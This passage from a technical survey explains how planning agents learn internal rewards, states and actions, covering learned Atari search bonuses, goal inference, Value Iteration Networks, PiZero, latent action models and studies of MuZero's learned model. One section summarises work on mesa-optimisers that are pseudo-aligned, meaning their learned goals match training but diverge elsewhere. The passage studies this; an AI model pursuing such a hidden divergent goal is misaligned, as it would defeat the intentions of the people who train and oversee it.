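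| Game | Ordinary search | Search with learned bonuses | Better of the two larger searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |
| UpNDown | 127,515 | 103,351 | 144,410 |

Guo and colleagues chose the learning rate based on results in Ms. Pacman and Q*Bert. This may have inflated the results for those two games, but it cannot explain the result in StarGunner. The result in Asterix shows that searching more sometimes works better than changing the reward.

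In Q*Bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by falling off. In one position near the edge, the network assigned a penalty to the move that led off the pyramid, although the game's score does not change at that move or during the fall. The search has trouble connecting a move to a loss many frames later, and the penalty makes up for this. It would be wrong to read the penalty as part of the game's scoring, but the agent does have a good reason to avoid falling.

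### Goals, planning flaws and false beliefs

If the rewards inside an agent are a poor guide to what it wants, an observer might try to infer what it wants from its actions, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But the same action can have several explanations. An agent at A that takes the side exit may not care about reaching the goal, may want the 10 but look only one step ahead, or may believe that the way from B to the goal is blocked.

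Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour rules out no reward function at all. Three of the possible explanations are especially simple:

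- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does, and its planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing what π does, and its planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

More generally, if p and R explain the behaviour, so does an agent that has the opposite reward and tries to get as little of it as possible. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because the same explanations fit its behaviour there too. Without further assumptions, an assistant trying to serve the agent's goal could not rule out losing at least half of the maximum possible loss.

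Choosing the simplest explanation does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation can generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three explanations above add only a few lines to the policy, which puts them among the shortest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple.

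This argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account of a person's goals and biases that we would find sensible must be longer. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. An engineer who wrote an agent's search algorithm is in a better position than the observer in their argument, because the engineer already knows much of p.

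False beliefs cause a similar problem. The agent at the locked door seems to prefer a penalty of 100 to a penalty of 15 if we judge it by the true transitions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) addresses this by first inferring what a person believes from their actions in tasks whose rewards are known. The method finds the transitions under which those actions would be nearly optimal, then uses them to infer what the person wants in a new task. It needs several known tasks, because the actions in a single task can be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the target. In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs.

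Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The players' actions made more sense for a slower game than the real one. An assistant program used the slower game to work out where a player was trying to go, then took the action that would move the spacecraft there in the real game. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

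The better landings show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real dynamics are too demanding to plan with. A player who understood the game but could not plan fast enough might also act as if the game were slower.

An observer who knows an agent's goals can infer its beliefs from its behaviour, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates with an agent that chooses between two treatments. If the observer knows neither the goals nor the beliefs, they need some other assumption to infer either.

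Recent methods avoid this problem by learning from examples or by narrowing the question. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns how agents behave when they pursue each of several goals, then checks which pattern best fits a new agent's first steps, which allows for habitual mistakes. Compared with existing methods, it raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5 for agents with systematic biases and by about 0.1 to 0.3 for suboptimal ones.

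Goal inference is still unreliable. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four methods of predicting an agent's goal from part of its path. The best method was right 14% of the time given the first tenth of the path and 56% given the whole path. It did about as well on agents that were new to it.

Other researchers measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 measure by Everitt and colleagues that accounts for an agent's abilities, so that lack of skill does not count as lack of interest. It also cites Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that behavioural measures work poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and multiple agents. *Position* (2026) calls for automated ways to infer the objectives behind an agent's actions, because human interpretation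 is slow, subjective and hard to scale.

### When a different reward is a different goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider the possibility that training produces a network that itself searches for good plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses to judge plans its mesa-objective. This may differ from the base objective, which is what the training process rewards. They call the network pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree in training but differ elsewhere. They also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's actions.

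Something similar can happen when an agent judges its plans with a learned value function. *Reward Function Design* explains that training makes this function approximate the true reward, but that the two differ in unfamiliar situations.

A shaped reward also differs from the base objective, but it does no harm to an agent that plans well. To tell it apart from a truly different goal, we have to look at what happens in new situations. Suppose the path from B to the goal closes, so B now leads to a dead end with a true reward of 0. Three agents know about the change and plan all the way to the end. One uses the true rewards, another uses the shaped rewards, and the third uses rewards under which B is worth 6 for its own sake.

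| Agent's rewards | A to B | B to goal | B to dead end | Choice at A after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 10 | 0 | Side exit |
| Shaped | 6 | 4 | −6 | Side exit |
| B valued for itself | 6 | 4 | 0 | B |

Before the closure, all three agents go to B and then to the goal. The last two also have identical rewards for every move possible at that time. They differ only in the reward for moving from B to the dead end, which their behaviour can't reveal because that move is impossible then. An observer with access to the agents' reward functions could find the difference before the closure by checking that reward.

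After the closure, the agent that values B for itself goes there and earns nothing in the task. But an observer who sees an agent go to B cannot be sure that it has a different goal. An agent with the true rewards would also go there if it had not learned of the closure. So would an agent with the shaped rewards that looked only one step ahead, because it would count the 6 for entering B but not the −6 that follows. The agent with the true rewards would go to the side exit if it were told about the closure, and the agent with the shaped rewards would do so if it could look two steps ahead. The agent that values B for itself would still go to B after either change.

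## Planners trained to invent their own states, actions and rewards

The Atari agents of Guo and colleagues planned with learned bonuses, but they searched a game emulator whose states, actions and transitions were exact. Other researchers build a planner into a neural network and train the whole network to act or predict well. The network learns whatever rewards, transitions or actions make the planner useful. Most of this training never compares what the network learns with the real task, so there is little reason to expect the two to match.

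### Value iteration inside a network

Tamar and colleagues assume that solving some planning problem would help the agent in its task, but they do not specify the problem. In a Value Iteration Network, the designer chooses a rough layout, such as a grid of cells with a certain number of internal actions, and training determines the rest.

In their main experiment, the agent sees its own position and an image of a map with obstacles and a goal. The network then does the following:

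1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, turns the map into a reward for each cell.
2. For each internal action, another filter computes a Q-value for every cell from the rewards and values in the 3 × 3 block around it.
3. Each cell's new value is the largest of its Q-values.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat K times.
5. A final layer turns the Q-values at the agent's own cell into probabilities for the real moves.

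Steps 2 and 3 are a Bellman update written as operations on an image:

Q(a, cell) = Σ over neighbours n of [ w_R(a, n) · R(n) + w_V(a, n) · V(n) ]

V(cell) = max over a of Q(a, cell)

The weights w_V replace discounted transition probabilities. If an internal action moves the agent one cell to the right and the discount is 0.9, the filter needs a weight of 0.9 on the right-hand neighbour and 0 everywhere else. If the action instead moves the agent up one time in ten and down one time in ten, the weights are 0.72 for right, 0.09 for up and 0.09 for down. But the weights are ordinary network parameters, so training can also produce values that don't correspond to any set of probabilities. Engineers call the second line max-pooling. Each round spreads the goal's effect one cell further, as in the corridor example, so larger maps need a larger K.

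It is possible to calculate how a small change in any of these weights would change the network's output, so all the weights can be trained together. Each training example pairs a map with an expert's move. The error depends on how much probability the network gave to that move, and backpropagation carries it back through all K rounds to the filters and the reward map.

On new 28 × 28 maps, the planning network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a conventional convolutional network. On 8 × 8 maps the gap was small, at 99.6% against 97.9%. The conventional network was only slightly worse at predicting single expert moves, with an error of 0.13 against 0.11. A third network, with a different layout, had the lowest error, 0.09, but completed only 76.6% of its routes. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the planning network makes its mistakes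 on parts of the route where they matter less.

Repeating the filters K times also makes the network deep, which might have explained its success. To check this, Tamar and colleagues gave each round its own filters, which kept the depth but removed the need to repeat the same update. Success on 16 × 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and from 98.2% to 91.9% when both networks were trained on a fifth of the data.

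### Walls that do not block

The network in this experiment was trained only on the expert's moves, without rewards, so it had to learn its own reward map. The learned rewards were very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else.

The transitions were stranger because the network used the same filters at every cell, so an internal action had the same effect whether or not a wall was in the way. In the internal planning problem, the agent could walk through obstacles. It still planned good routes because the reward map heavily penalized entering obstacles.

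Suppose each step has a reward of -1, and the goal is 4 steps away through a wall or 14 steps away around it. Without a penalty for entering the wall, the planner goes through it. With any penalty above 10, it goes around, which is also the right choice in the task. On a map where the detour is 60 steps longer than the route through the wall, the penalty has to be above 60. The locked-door model had the same kind of false transition, but its penalty for that route was too small to offset it.

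Ng and colleagues proved that some reward shaping leaves the best plan unchanged, but the wall penalty has to change it, because the best plan without the penalty is wrong. Someone who read only the transitions would conclude that the agent expects to pass through walls, while the rewards alone might suggest that it avoids walls but would cross one for a large enough reward. Predicting the agent's routes requires running the planner on the transitions and rewards together.

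The network can also learn by trial and error instead of from an expert. Tamar and colleagues gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. On new 16 × 16 maps it succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for a conventional network. Training used these real rewards only to measure how well the network was doing, and did not require its internal reward map to resemble them.

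### Planning on a map that is too coarse

In the grid experiments, the planner's internal states at least corresponded to real positions. Tamar and colleagues also tried tasks where the planner's map was much less detailed than the real environment.

One task was to steer a particle to a goal by applying horizontal and vertical forces. The particle had mass and inertia, and it could bounce off obstacles. The planner worked on a 16 × 16 grid that did not represent velocity or force. A second part of the network used the planner's values for the 5 × 5 block around the particle to choose the forces. On 40 new maps, the particle ended at an average distance of 0.35 from the goal, compared with 0.59 for a conventional network. The internal problem was only partly learned, because Tamar and colleagues had just 200 training maps and so initialized the filters to ordinary grid moves.

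In another test, the network planned routes across photographs of Mars, where any slope of 10 degrees or more counted as an obstacle. It received no elevation data and no labels showing where the obstacles were, but succeeded 84.8% of the time. A standard planner succeeded 90.3% of the time using an obstacle map from a classifier trained on the true labels. The network's invented rewards therefore largely replaced an obstacle detector.

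The WebNav task had the largest gap between the planner's states and the real ones. Given a four-sentence query, the agent had to follow links to a target page on a version of Wikipedia for schools, which has more than 6,000 pages and up to 292 links on a page. The planner's states were only the top two levels of categories, which make up less than 3% of the site. Its transitions were the links between these categories, and the planner gave a category a high reward if the category's text resembled the query. The network then learned to use the resulting values to choose among the real links.

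A run counted as a success if every correct link was among the network's top four choices. When runs started at the site's root page, the planner made almost no difference. The network with a planner succeeded in 1,030 of 2,000 queries and the one without in 1,025. When runs started at random pages, the planner raised the success rate modestly, from 7.6% (304 of 4,000 queries) to 8.7% (346). Tamar and colleagues give a plausible explanation. An agent that starts in the wrong part of the site has to go back towards the root before it can get closer to the target, and a planner can represent that detour even if it knows only the categories.

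### Steps with no fixed length

A Value Iteration Network still needs a designer to lay out its states. Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2017), in *The Predictron*, leave the states to training as well. The predictron encodes its input as a latent state and applies a learned model to it several times. Each application gives a new latent state, a reward r, a discount γ and an estimate v of the value still to come. After k steps, the estimate of total future reward is

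g = r₁ + γ₁(r₂ + γ₂(… + γₖ₋₁(rₖ + γₖvₖ)…))

Training compares estimates like this one with the total reward that followed in the task, but it doesn't check the parts that make up each estimate. If the true total is 5, an internal step could have a reward of 1, a discount of 0.8 and a remaining value of 5, or a reward of −3, a discount of 1 and a remaining value of 8. Both predict the total exactly, even if neither reward ever occurs in the task.

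An internal step also has no fixed length in real time. Silver and colleagues point out that a single step could jump to the end of a corridor. They saw something similar when they trained a predictron to predict the path a simple policy would take through a 13 × 13 maze. It was trained only on finished paths, but it built its predictions in pieces from the starting point. It often added several moves in one internal step, and it predicted one easy path in two steps.

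The predictron has no internal actions, so the candidate actions have to come from outside the model. In a simulated game of pool, Silver and colleagues gave it 256 possible opening shots, one at a time, and played the one with the highest predicted chance of pocketing balls. These shots pocketed 27 balls in 50 games, compared with 10 for an equally deep conventional network. In both pool and mazes, predictions became much less accurate when Silver and colleagues fixed all the internal rewards at 0 and the discounts at 1. The invented rewards therefore helped the model predict, even though they need not correspond to any event on the table.

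### A search space cut off from the task

Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *AI planning in the imagination*, describe an agent, PiZero, whose search space is "completely decoupled" from the real environment. The states, actions, rewards and values it plans with need not correspond to anything in the task, or even be of the same type. For example, a planner with a few discrete actions can control an agent whose real actions are continuous.

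An encoder turns the agent's memory and latest observation into a latent state of 64 numbers. The planner then runs Monte Carlo tree search from this state, building a tree of possible futures. In each round, it follows the branches that look best or that it has rarely tried, uses the learned model to add one new state, and carries that state's value back up the tree. PiZero has 4 internal actions and runs 10 rounds per decision. A decoder then turns the result of the search into a real action.

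The usual method of training does not work here, because standard tree search makes abrupt choices between branches and so an error can't be passed back through it smoothly. Martin and Sandholm use an evolution strategy instead. They add random noise z to all the network's weights x and play an episode, then subtract the same noise and play another. If the first episode scores higher, the weights should move in the direction of the noise. If it scores lower, they should move the other way. The full update averages over many such pairs:

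change in x ∝ Σ [ score(x + σz) − score(x − σz) ] · z

Here σ sets the size of the noise. The episode score is the only training signal, so no part of the update measures whether internal rewards match real ones or whether internal states predict anything.

Martin and Sandholm tested PiZero on six problems:

- finding a short route through ten cities
- pushing boxes onto targets in Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable
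- collecting coins on an 8 × 8 grid in 20 moves
- the number game 2048
- placing facilities close to their clients
- a simplified Pacman, including a version in which the player sees only the nearby part of the maze

The real actions included choosing one of ten cities and choosing any point in a square, so four internal actions could not match them one for one.

Martin and Sandholm mainly compared PiZero with AlphaZero, which searches with an exact simulator of the task. With equal running time, PiZero did better on the city routes, in Sokoban and at collecting coins. They report the scores as learning curves averaged over five trials, without a table of final results. AlphaZero trains its network to match the results of its searches, while PiZero directly maximises its score, so some of PiZero's advantage may come from the training method and not from the invented search space.

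Martin and Sandholm wanted PiZero to be able to plan with compound actions, such as walking all the way to a distant coin, but a high score doesn't show that any of its internal actions has such a meaning. Swapping two internal actions everywhere in the network wouldn't change how the agent plays. The encoder could even compute the next move by itself, then produce a latent state from which the search always returns the code for that move. The agent would score just as well, although the search would contribute nothing to the choice. Success therefore shows that an invented problem can be useful, but not what the problem contains or whether the agent uses it to look ahead.

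### Keeping the real actions and rewards

Researchers can test whether an agent benefits from looking ahead by changing how far ahead it looks after training. They have done this with two designs that stay closer to the task.

*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) describes its network as a "grounded" predictron. It also learns its own latent states, but each internal step stands for a real option, such as moving left until the next junction. Training compares the predicted reward, option length and value of the resulting state with what happens in the task, so a predicted reward of 2 is supposed to mean a real reward of 2.

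They tested the network on a maze in which the agent had 20 steps to collect as many targets as possible. Each target gave a reward of 2 and each step a reward of −0.2. One version was deterministic. In the other, targets sometimes moved and options were sometimes repeated. The table gives average rewards, using five-step planning for the methods that plan.

| Method | Deterministic maze | Random maze |
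|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest target | 8.61 | 7.58 |
| Model-free network | 8.66 | 7.85 |
| Planning with predicted images | 9.30 | 7.55 |
| Value prediction network | 9.29 | 8.11 |

The network that predicted images did as well as the value prediction network when images were easy to predict, but slightly worse than the nearest-target rule when they were not. Oh and colleagues explain that it predicted the average of the possible images. Like the ball predicted to be in the middle of a fork, such an image shows something that never happens, and its value need not equal the average value of the real possibilities. A network that predicts values can get that average right without predicting an image.

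Planning further ahead after training generally helped. A network trained with five-step planning and ten-step predictions did best when it planned ten steps ahead. Unlike PiZero's scores alone, this result is evidence that the internal steps carry real information about the future.

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger) keeps the planning problem close to the task but lets the agent invent its own planning procedure. The model learns to predict real states, rewards and values. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in this model. At each step it picks an action from the real game, and it can also return to the current state to try something else. Imaginary steps earn no reward, so the agent learns to use them only to improve its real moves.

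After 50 million frames of Sokoban, this agent solved about 95% of levels, while the same learning algorithm without the model solved 57%. The agent did significantly better when Chung and colleagues gave it more imaginary steps after training. Versions whose model was not trained to predict states learned markedly worse, which suggests that letting a model choose its own states is not always an advantage.

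Because the model predicts game screens, people can look at the plans. In one Sokoban position, the agent imagined four sequences that pushed different boxes towards targets, then followed the third for its next five moves. But when plans are made of real actions, a short plan may cover few decisions. In Q*Bert, the player chooses where to hop only once every five or more actions, so a five-step plan covers a single choice, and Thinker appeared to gain nothing there. An internal step with no fixed length, like the predictron's, could in principle cover several hops.

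| Design | Internal states | Internal actions | Internal rewards | One internal step | What training checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Iteration Network (grid) | Cells chosen by the designer | Number chosen by the designer, effects learned | Free | A move within a 3 × 3 block | Match with expert moves, or reward earned |
| Predictron | Free | None | Free | No fixed length | Total future reward |
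| PiZero | Free | Four, effects learned | Free | No fixed length | Episode score |
| Value prediction network | Free | Real options | Match the task's | One real option | Rewards, values and option lengths |
| Thinker | Match features of real states | Real actions, plus a reset | Match the task's | One real action | States, rewards, values and actions |

### Actions learned from video

Most of the designs in the table need a record of the actions the agent or an expert took. Ordinary video has no such record, since it shows a hand moving but not the signals that moved it. Latent action models instead invent a set of actions that would explain the changes from one frame to the next.

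Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, do this with a method called LAPO. They train two networks together on consecutive frames o and o′. An inverse model sees both frames and produces a code z. A forward model sees the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Training minimises the prediction error:

z = inverse(o, o′)

error = ‖forward(o, z) − o′‖²

The inverse model could copy the whole second frame into the code. To prevent this, Schmidt and Jiang build each code from a limited set of vectors, so that it can hold only a short description of what changed. In a simple video game, the shortest useful description is often the button that the player pressed. If one code always appears when the character steps left, the forward model learns to move the character left when it receives that code, even though it was given no information about a left button.

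The next stage trains a policy to predict, from the current frame, which code the expert in the video would produce next. This policy cannot control anything until its codes are translated into real commands. A decoder can learn the translation directly from a small set of recorded actions. If the agent can play the real game, it can also learn from rewards and may then outperform the expert it imitated.

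Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on 16 games from the Procgen benchmark, using about 8 million frames of expert play. After 4 million frames of trial and error, LAPO's agents matched the expert on average and beat it in 9 games. Agents that started from scratch reached 44% of the expert's performance after the same amount of trial and error. Without any trial and error, fewer than 256 recorded actions were enough for LAPO to match the agents that had started from scratch.

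In many games the codes formed clusters that lined up with the real buttons, but not always one to one. In the game BigFish, each button had four clusters, probably because the same button has different effects in different places. The codes were more fragmented in games where the screen scrolls. There the forward model has to draw parts of the level that were previously off screen, so the code must describe them too. One code can also stand for different buttons in different states, like "east" in the folded grid. Schmidt and Jiang think this is why a decoder given only the code, and not the state, eventually stopped improving with more recorded actions.

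*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that if the people in the data behave differently enough from one another, their actions can be identified in each situation, but only up to a relabelling that may change from one situation to the next. Under further conditions, including continuity, one relabelling works everywhere. Even then, one cannot tell from the data alone which label means "left", so that information has to come from outside. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) studies a similar question for LAPO and offers an explanation of why discrete codes work well in practice.

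*Genie* (2024), an 11-billion-parameter model trained on unlabelled internet videos, generates playable worlds controlled by latent actions. Given a picture or sketch, it generates a scene, and the user moves through it frame by frame by choosing codes for these actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, places latent actions among the most abstract ways to control a model, because the model learns what counts as an action and people cannot specify one directly.

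An agent can also use the codes for more than imitation. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) uses existing data to improve a policy in the space of codes, and needs a few recorded actions only to translate the result into real actions. The agent therefore chooses between invented actions before they are connected to its body, so it is important that the codes describe things it can do.

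### Codes that follow the background

Suppose a camera films a robot arm in front of a tree on a windy day, and neither the arm's next movement nor the tree's can be predicted from the current frame. The tree changes more of the picture, with a variance of 9 compared with 1 for the arm. If the code can hold only one number, using it for the arm leaves an average squared error of 9, while using it for the tree leaves an error of 1. Training will therefore make the code record the tree's movement and not the arm's.

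*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem in a linear model. It connects latent action learning to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most, whether or not an agent caused the variation.

A larger code has room for information about the arm, but it still includes information about the tree. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove that in a linear model with enough background variation, every code that minimises the prediction error depends on the next frame's background. The forward model never sees that frame, so it can get information about what is new in the background only from the code. Leaving this information out would make the prediction worse.

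They found the same leak in LAPA, a non-linear latent action model, using robot videos and edited copies in which a different robot makes the same movement. They computed a code from an original first frame and an edited second frame, then gave the forward model the code and the original first frame. If the code had held only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot in its new position, but it looked like the edited robot. On a standard measure of image similarity, the prediction scored worse than usual by 7.3 decibels against the original second frame, but by only 1.9 decibels against the edited one.

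A leak like this could badly mislead a planner. Suppose a driving video shows a light turning green and the car moving off. If one code covers both changes, a planner that chooses among codes can choose to turn the light green. The plan looks good in the model, but no command to the car can change the light.

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much distractors harm LAPO on simulated walking and running bodies. They put moving videos behind the bodies, shook the camera and changed the bodies' colours. LAPO's latent action codes became so poor that its agents did worse than agents that imitated the few recorded actions available.

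Their improved method, LAOM, compares frames up to ten steps apart, predicts latent states instead of images and enlarges the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. A linear probe could then recover the real actions about eight times more accurately, but the agents' performance at most doubled. Nikulin and colleagues point out that the probe measures whether the code contains the real action, not how much else it contains. If the code also contains information about the background, a policy that imitates it has to predict the background too.

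Using a few recorded actions as labels while learning the codes helped much more. With labels for 2.5% of the data, performance rose 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of what an imitator with all the labels achieved. Labels also made smaller codes practical, since shrinking the codes from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and 63% without. But when the codes came from three kinds of body and the agent had to control a fourth, it did no better than an agent that learned from the labels alone.

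In the two LAPO studies, Schmidt and Jiang found it important to limit the codes to a fixed set of vectors, but Nikulin and colleagues found that this made the codes much worse, even without distractions. Some of the difference may arise because Procgen has a few discrete buttons, while the simulated bodies have continuous controls. Nikulin and colleagues also suspect that a tight limit does harm when the background explains more of the change than the action does, as it would with the windy tree.

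Lee and colleagues show why several remedies work. A good image encoder can ignore much of the background before the codes are learned. Recorded actions, or estimates of how things move across the image, give the code a target that does not depend on the background. Training can also compute the code from one view of a movement and use it to predict another view of the same movement, so only what the views share is useful. *Segment to Focus* (2026) looks for a remedy that needs no recorded actions while the codes are being learned.

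*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) presents Agent-State LAM, which predicts a compact description of the agent instead of the whole scene. The share of its codes' response due to background motion was less than half the share for LAOM's codes, even when the background videos ran at 16 times normal speed. The codes also transferred to new scenes. When codes from a video of an arm moving onto a pot were translated into robot commands and fed to a separate world model, the generated arm made the same movement. With a competing method's codes, the arm stayed over a towel.

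Hiding the background alone did not produce this result. A simpler version of the method that saw only the part of the image containing the agent found the right pose 40% of the time in a matching test, compared with 67% for the full method. The agent's appearance was still visible, so the codes could store that instead of its movement.

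## MuZero's learned model compared with the real game

An agent that plans with latent actions may choose one it cannot carry out. MuZero avoids this problem because its planner chooses among the game's real actions. It also trains on the game's real rewards, so only its latent states have no required meaning. Several research groups have compared these states, and the predictions MuZero makes from them, with what happens in the game.

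### Three functions and a search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, present MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero that replaces the game's exact rules with three learned functions:

- The representation function h turns past observations into a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari games it takes the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
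- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a latent state and gives a policy prior and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ). The policy prior is a first guess at which actions are good.

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, as PiZero does. Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts from the latent state of the current position. At every state it picks the action with the highest score:

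score(a) = Q(a) + 1.25 · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far by taking action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability the policy prior gives a. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a from this state, and N is the total for all actions. In the full formula, the constant 1.25 rises slowly as N grows. When a simulation reaches an action the search has not yet tried, it applies g and f once to add the new state to the tree. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then favours the action it visited most.

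The policy prior strongly influences which actions the search tries. Suppose two actions have the same Q, and the prior gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The search tries the likely action about 98 times before it tries the unlikely one, so a search of 50 simulations never tries the unlikely action.

For training, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game, encodes it, and applies the dynamics function five times with the actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up the errors at each step:

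loss = Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

The last term discourages large network weights θ. The reward target is the reward the game gave. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the value after them. The policy target is the share of visits the search gave to each action, so the search trains the policy prior, which then guides later searches.

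MuZero's loss has no term that compares a latent state with a board or a screen. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the agent can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. But MuZero is more constrained than PiZero, because each of its internal steps has to represent one real action and its predicted rewards have to match the game's.

MuZero also searches without the rules of the game. It receives a list of legal moves only for the current position, so deeper in the tree it can consider illegal ones. It can also search past the end of the game. The network quickly learns to give illegal moves a low prior probability because they never occur in the recorded games. It is also trained to keep predicting the same value after a game ends.

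### More thinking time in Go and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. In 42 of those games, it beat R2D2, the best earlier agent, which had no model.

Schrittwieser and colleagues varied how long the trained agent could search. In Go, they gave it up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. In Atari, scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior.

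The Go result compares two whole agents, each with its own policy and value networks, so it does not isolate the effect of the model. Still, if MuZero's model had been badly wrong about the positions it searched, MuZero should have gained less than AlphaZero from the extra search time. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari scores may have plateaued because the model is less accurate there, or because the policy prior had absorbed the benefits of search during training. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

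### Imagined states and encoded states

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined agents trained on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The real state is just the car's position and velocity, while the latent state in the agents they plotted was four numbers. The encoder largely preserved the layout of the real states but stretched it, so that states many moves apart were far apart in the latent space even if their positions and velocities were similar.

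They then traced a successful run twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and letting the dynamics function predict the rest of the trace from the same actions. The two traces should have coincided, but the predicted one went into a completely different region of the latent space. They saw this repeatedly, in different experiments.

Such a model can still make correct predictions, even though it is not faithful in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's sense. Training applies the prediction function to both encoded and imagined states, so the network can learn to represent one situation in two ways and predict the correct value from each.

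De Vries and colleagues also hid most of the real observations from their agents, so the agents had to act from imagined states. Every version they tested still solved the task when it saw only one observation in ten, although training had used three-step rollouts. The imagined states therefore contained enough information to drive the car. Having two codes can still waste data, because what the network learns about one may not carry over to the other.

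In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied larger games: 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screens. In the two board games, decoded positions were accurate after a few imagined steps and blurred after 20. In the Atari games, the decoded screens lost small moving objects first. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when given the encoding of a real screen. Training the decoder with MuZero also shaped the latent states, so an ordinary MuZero agent's states may be harder to decode.

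The decoder also reconstructed positions from a Gomoku search tree. The reconstructions were clear for legal positions but blurred where the search had placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after Black had already won. In one branch White completed five in a row after Black's win, yet the predicted value still favoured Black.

Guei and colleagues ran MuZero's learned model up to 100 steps past the end of 500 games, and its values stayed accurate for about 10 steps. This is useful because large search trees contain many positions past the end of the game, especially when the game is nearly over. These positions can't occur in a real game, but they do no harm as long as their values still reflect the real result.

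### Errors on unfamiliar plans

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether MuZero's model is value equivalent, as its training is meant to make it. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. They then measured the difference between the total discounted reward a sequence of actions would really earn and the total the model predicted.

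The first test used the policy that had collected the training data, for which the model should be most accurate. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training had covered. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own behaviour.

Jinke He and colleagues next tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating policies that the same agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout,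 perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. The researchers point out that a deeper search will not find a better policy if the model does not predict that the policy is good.

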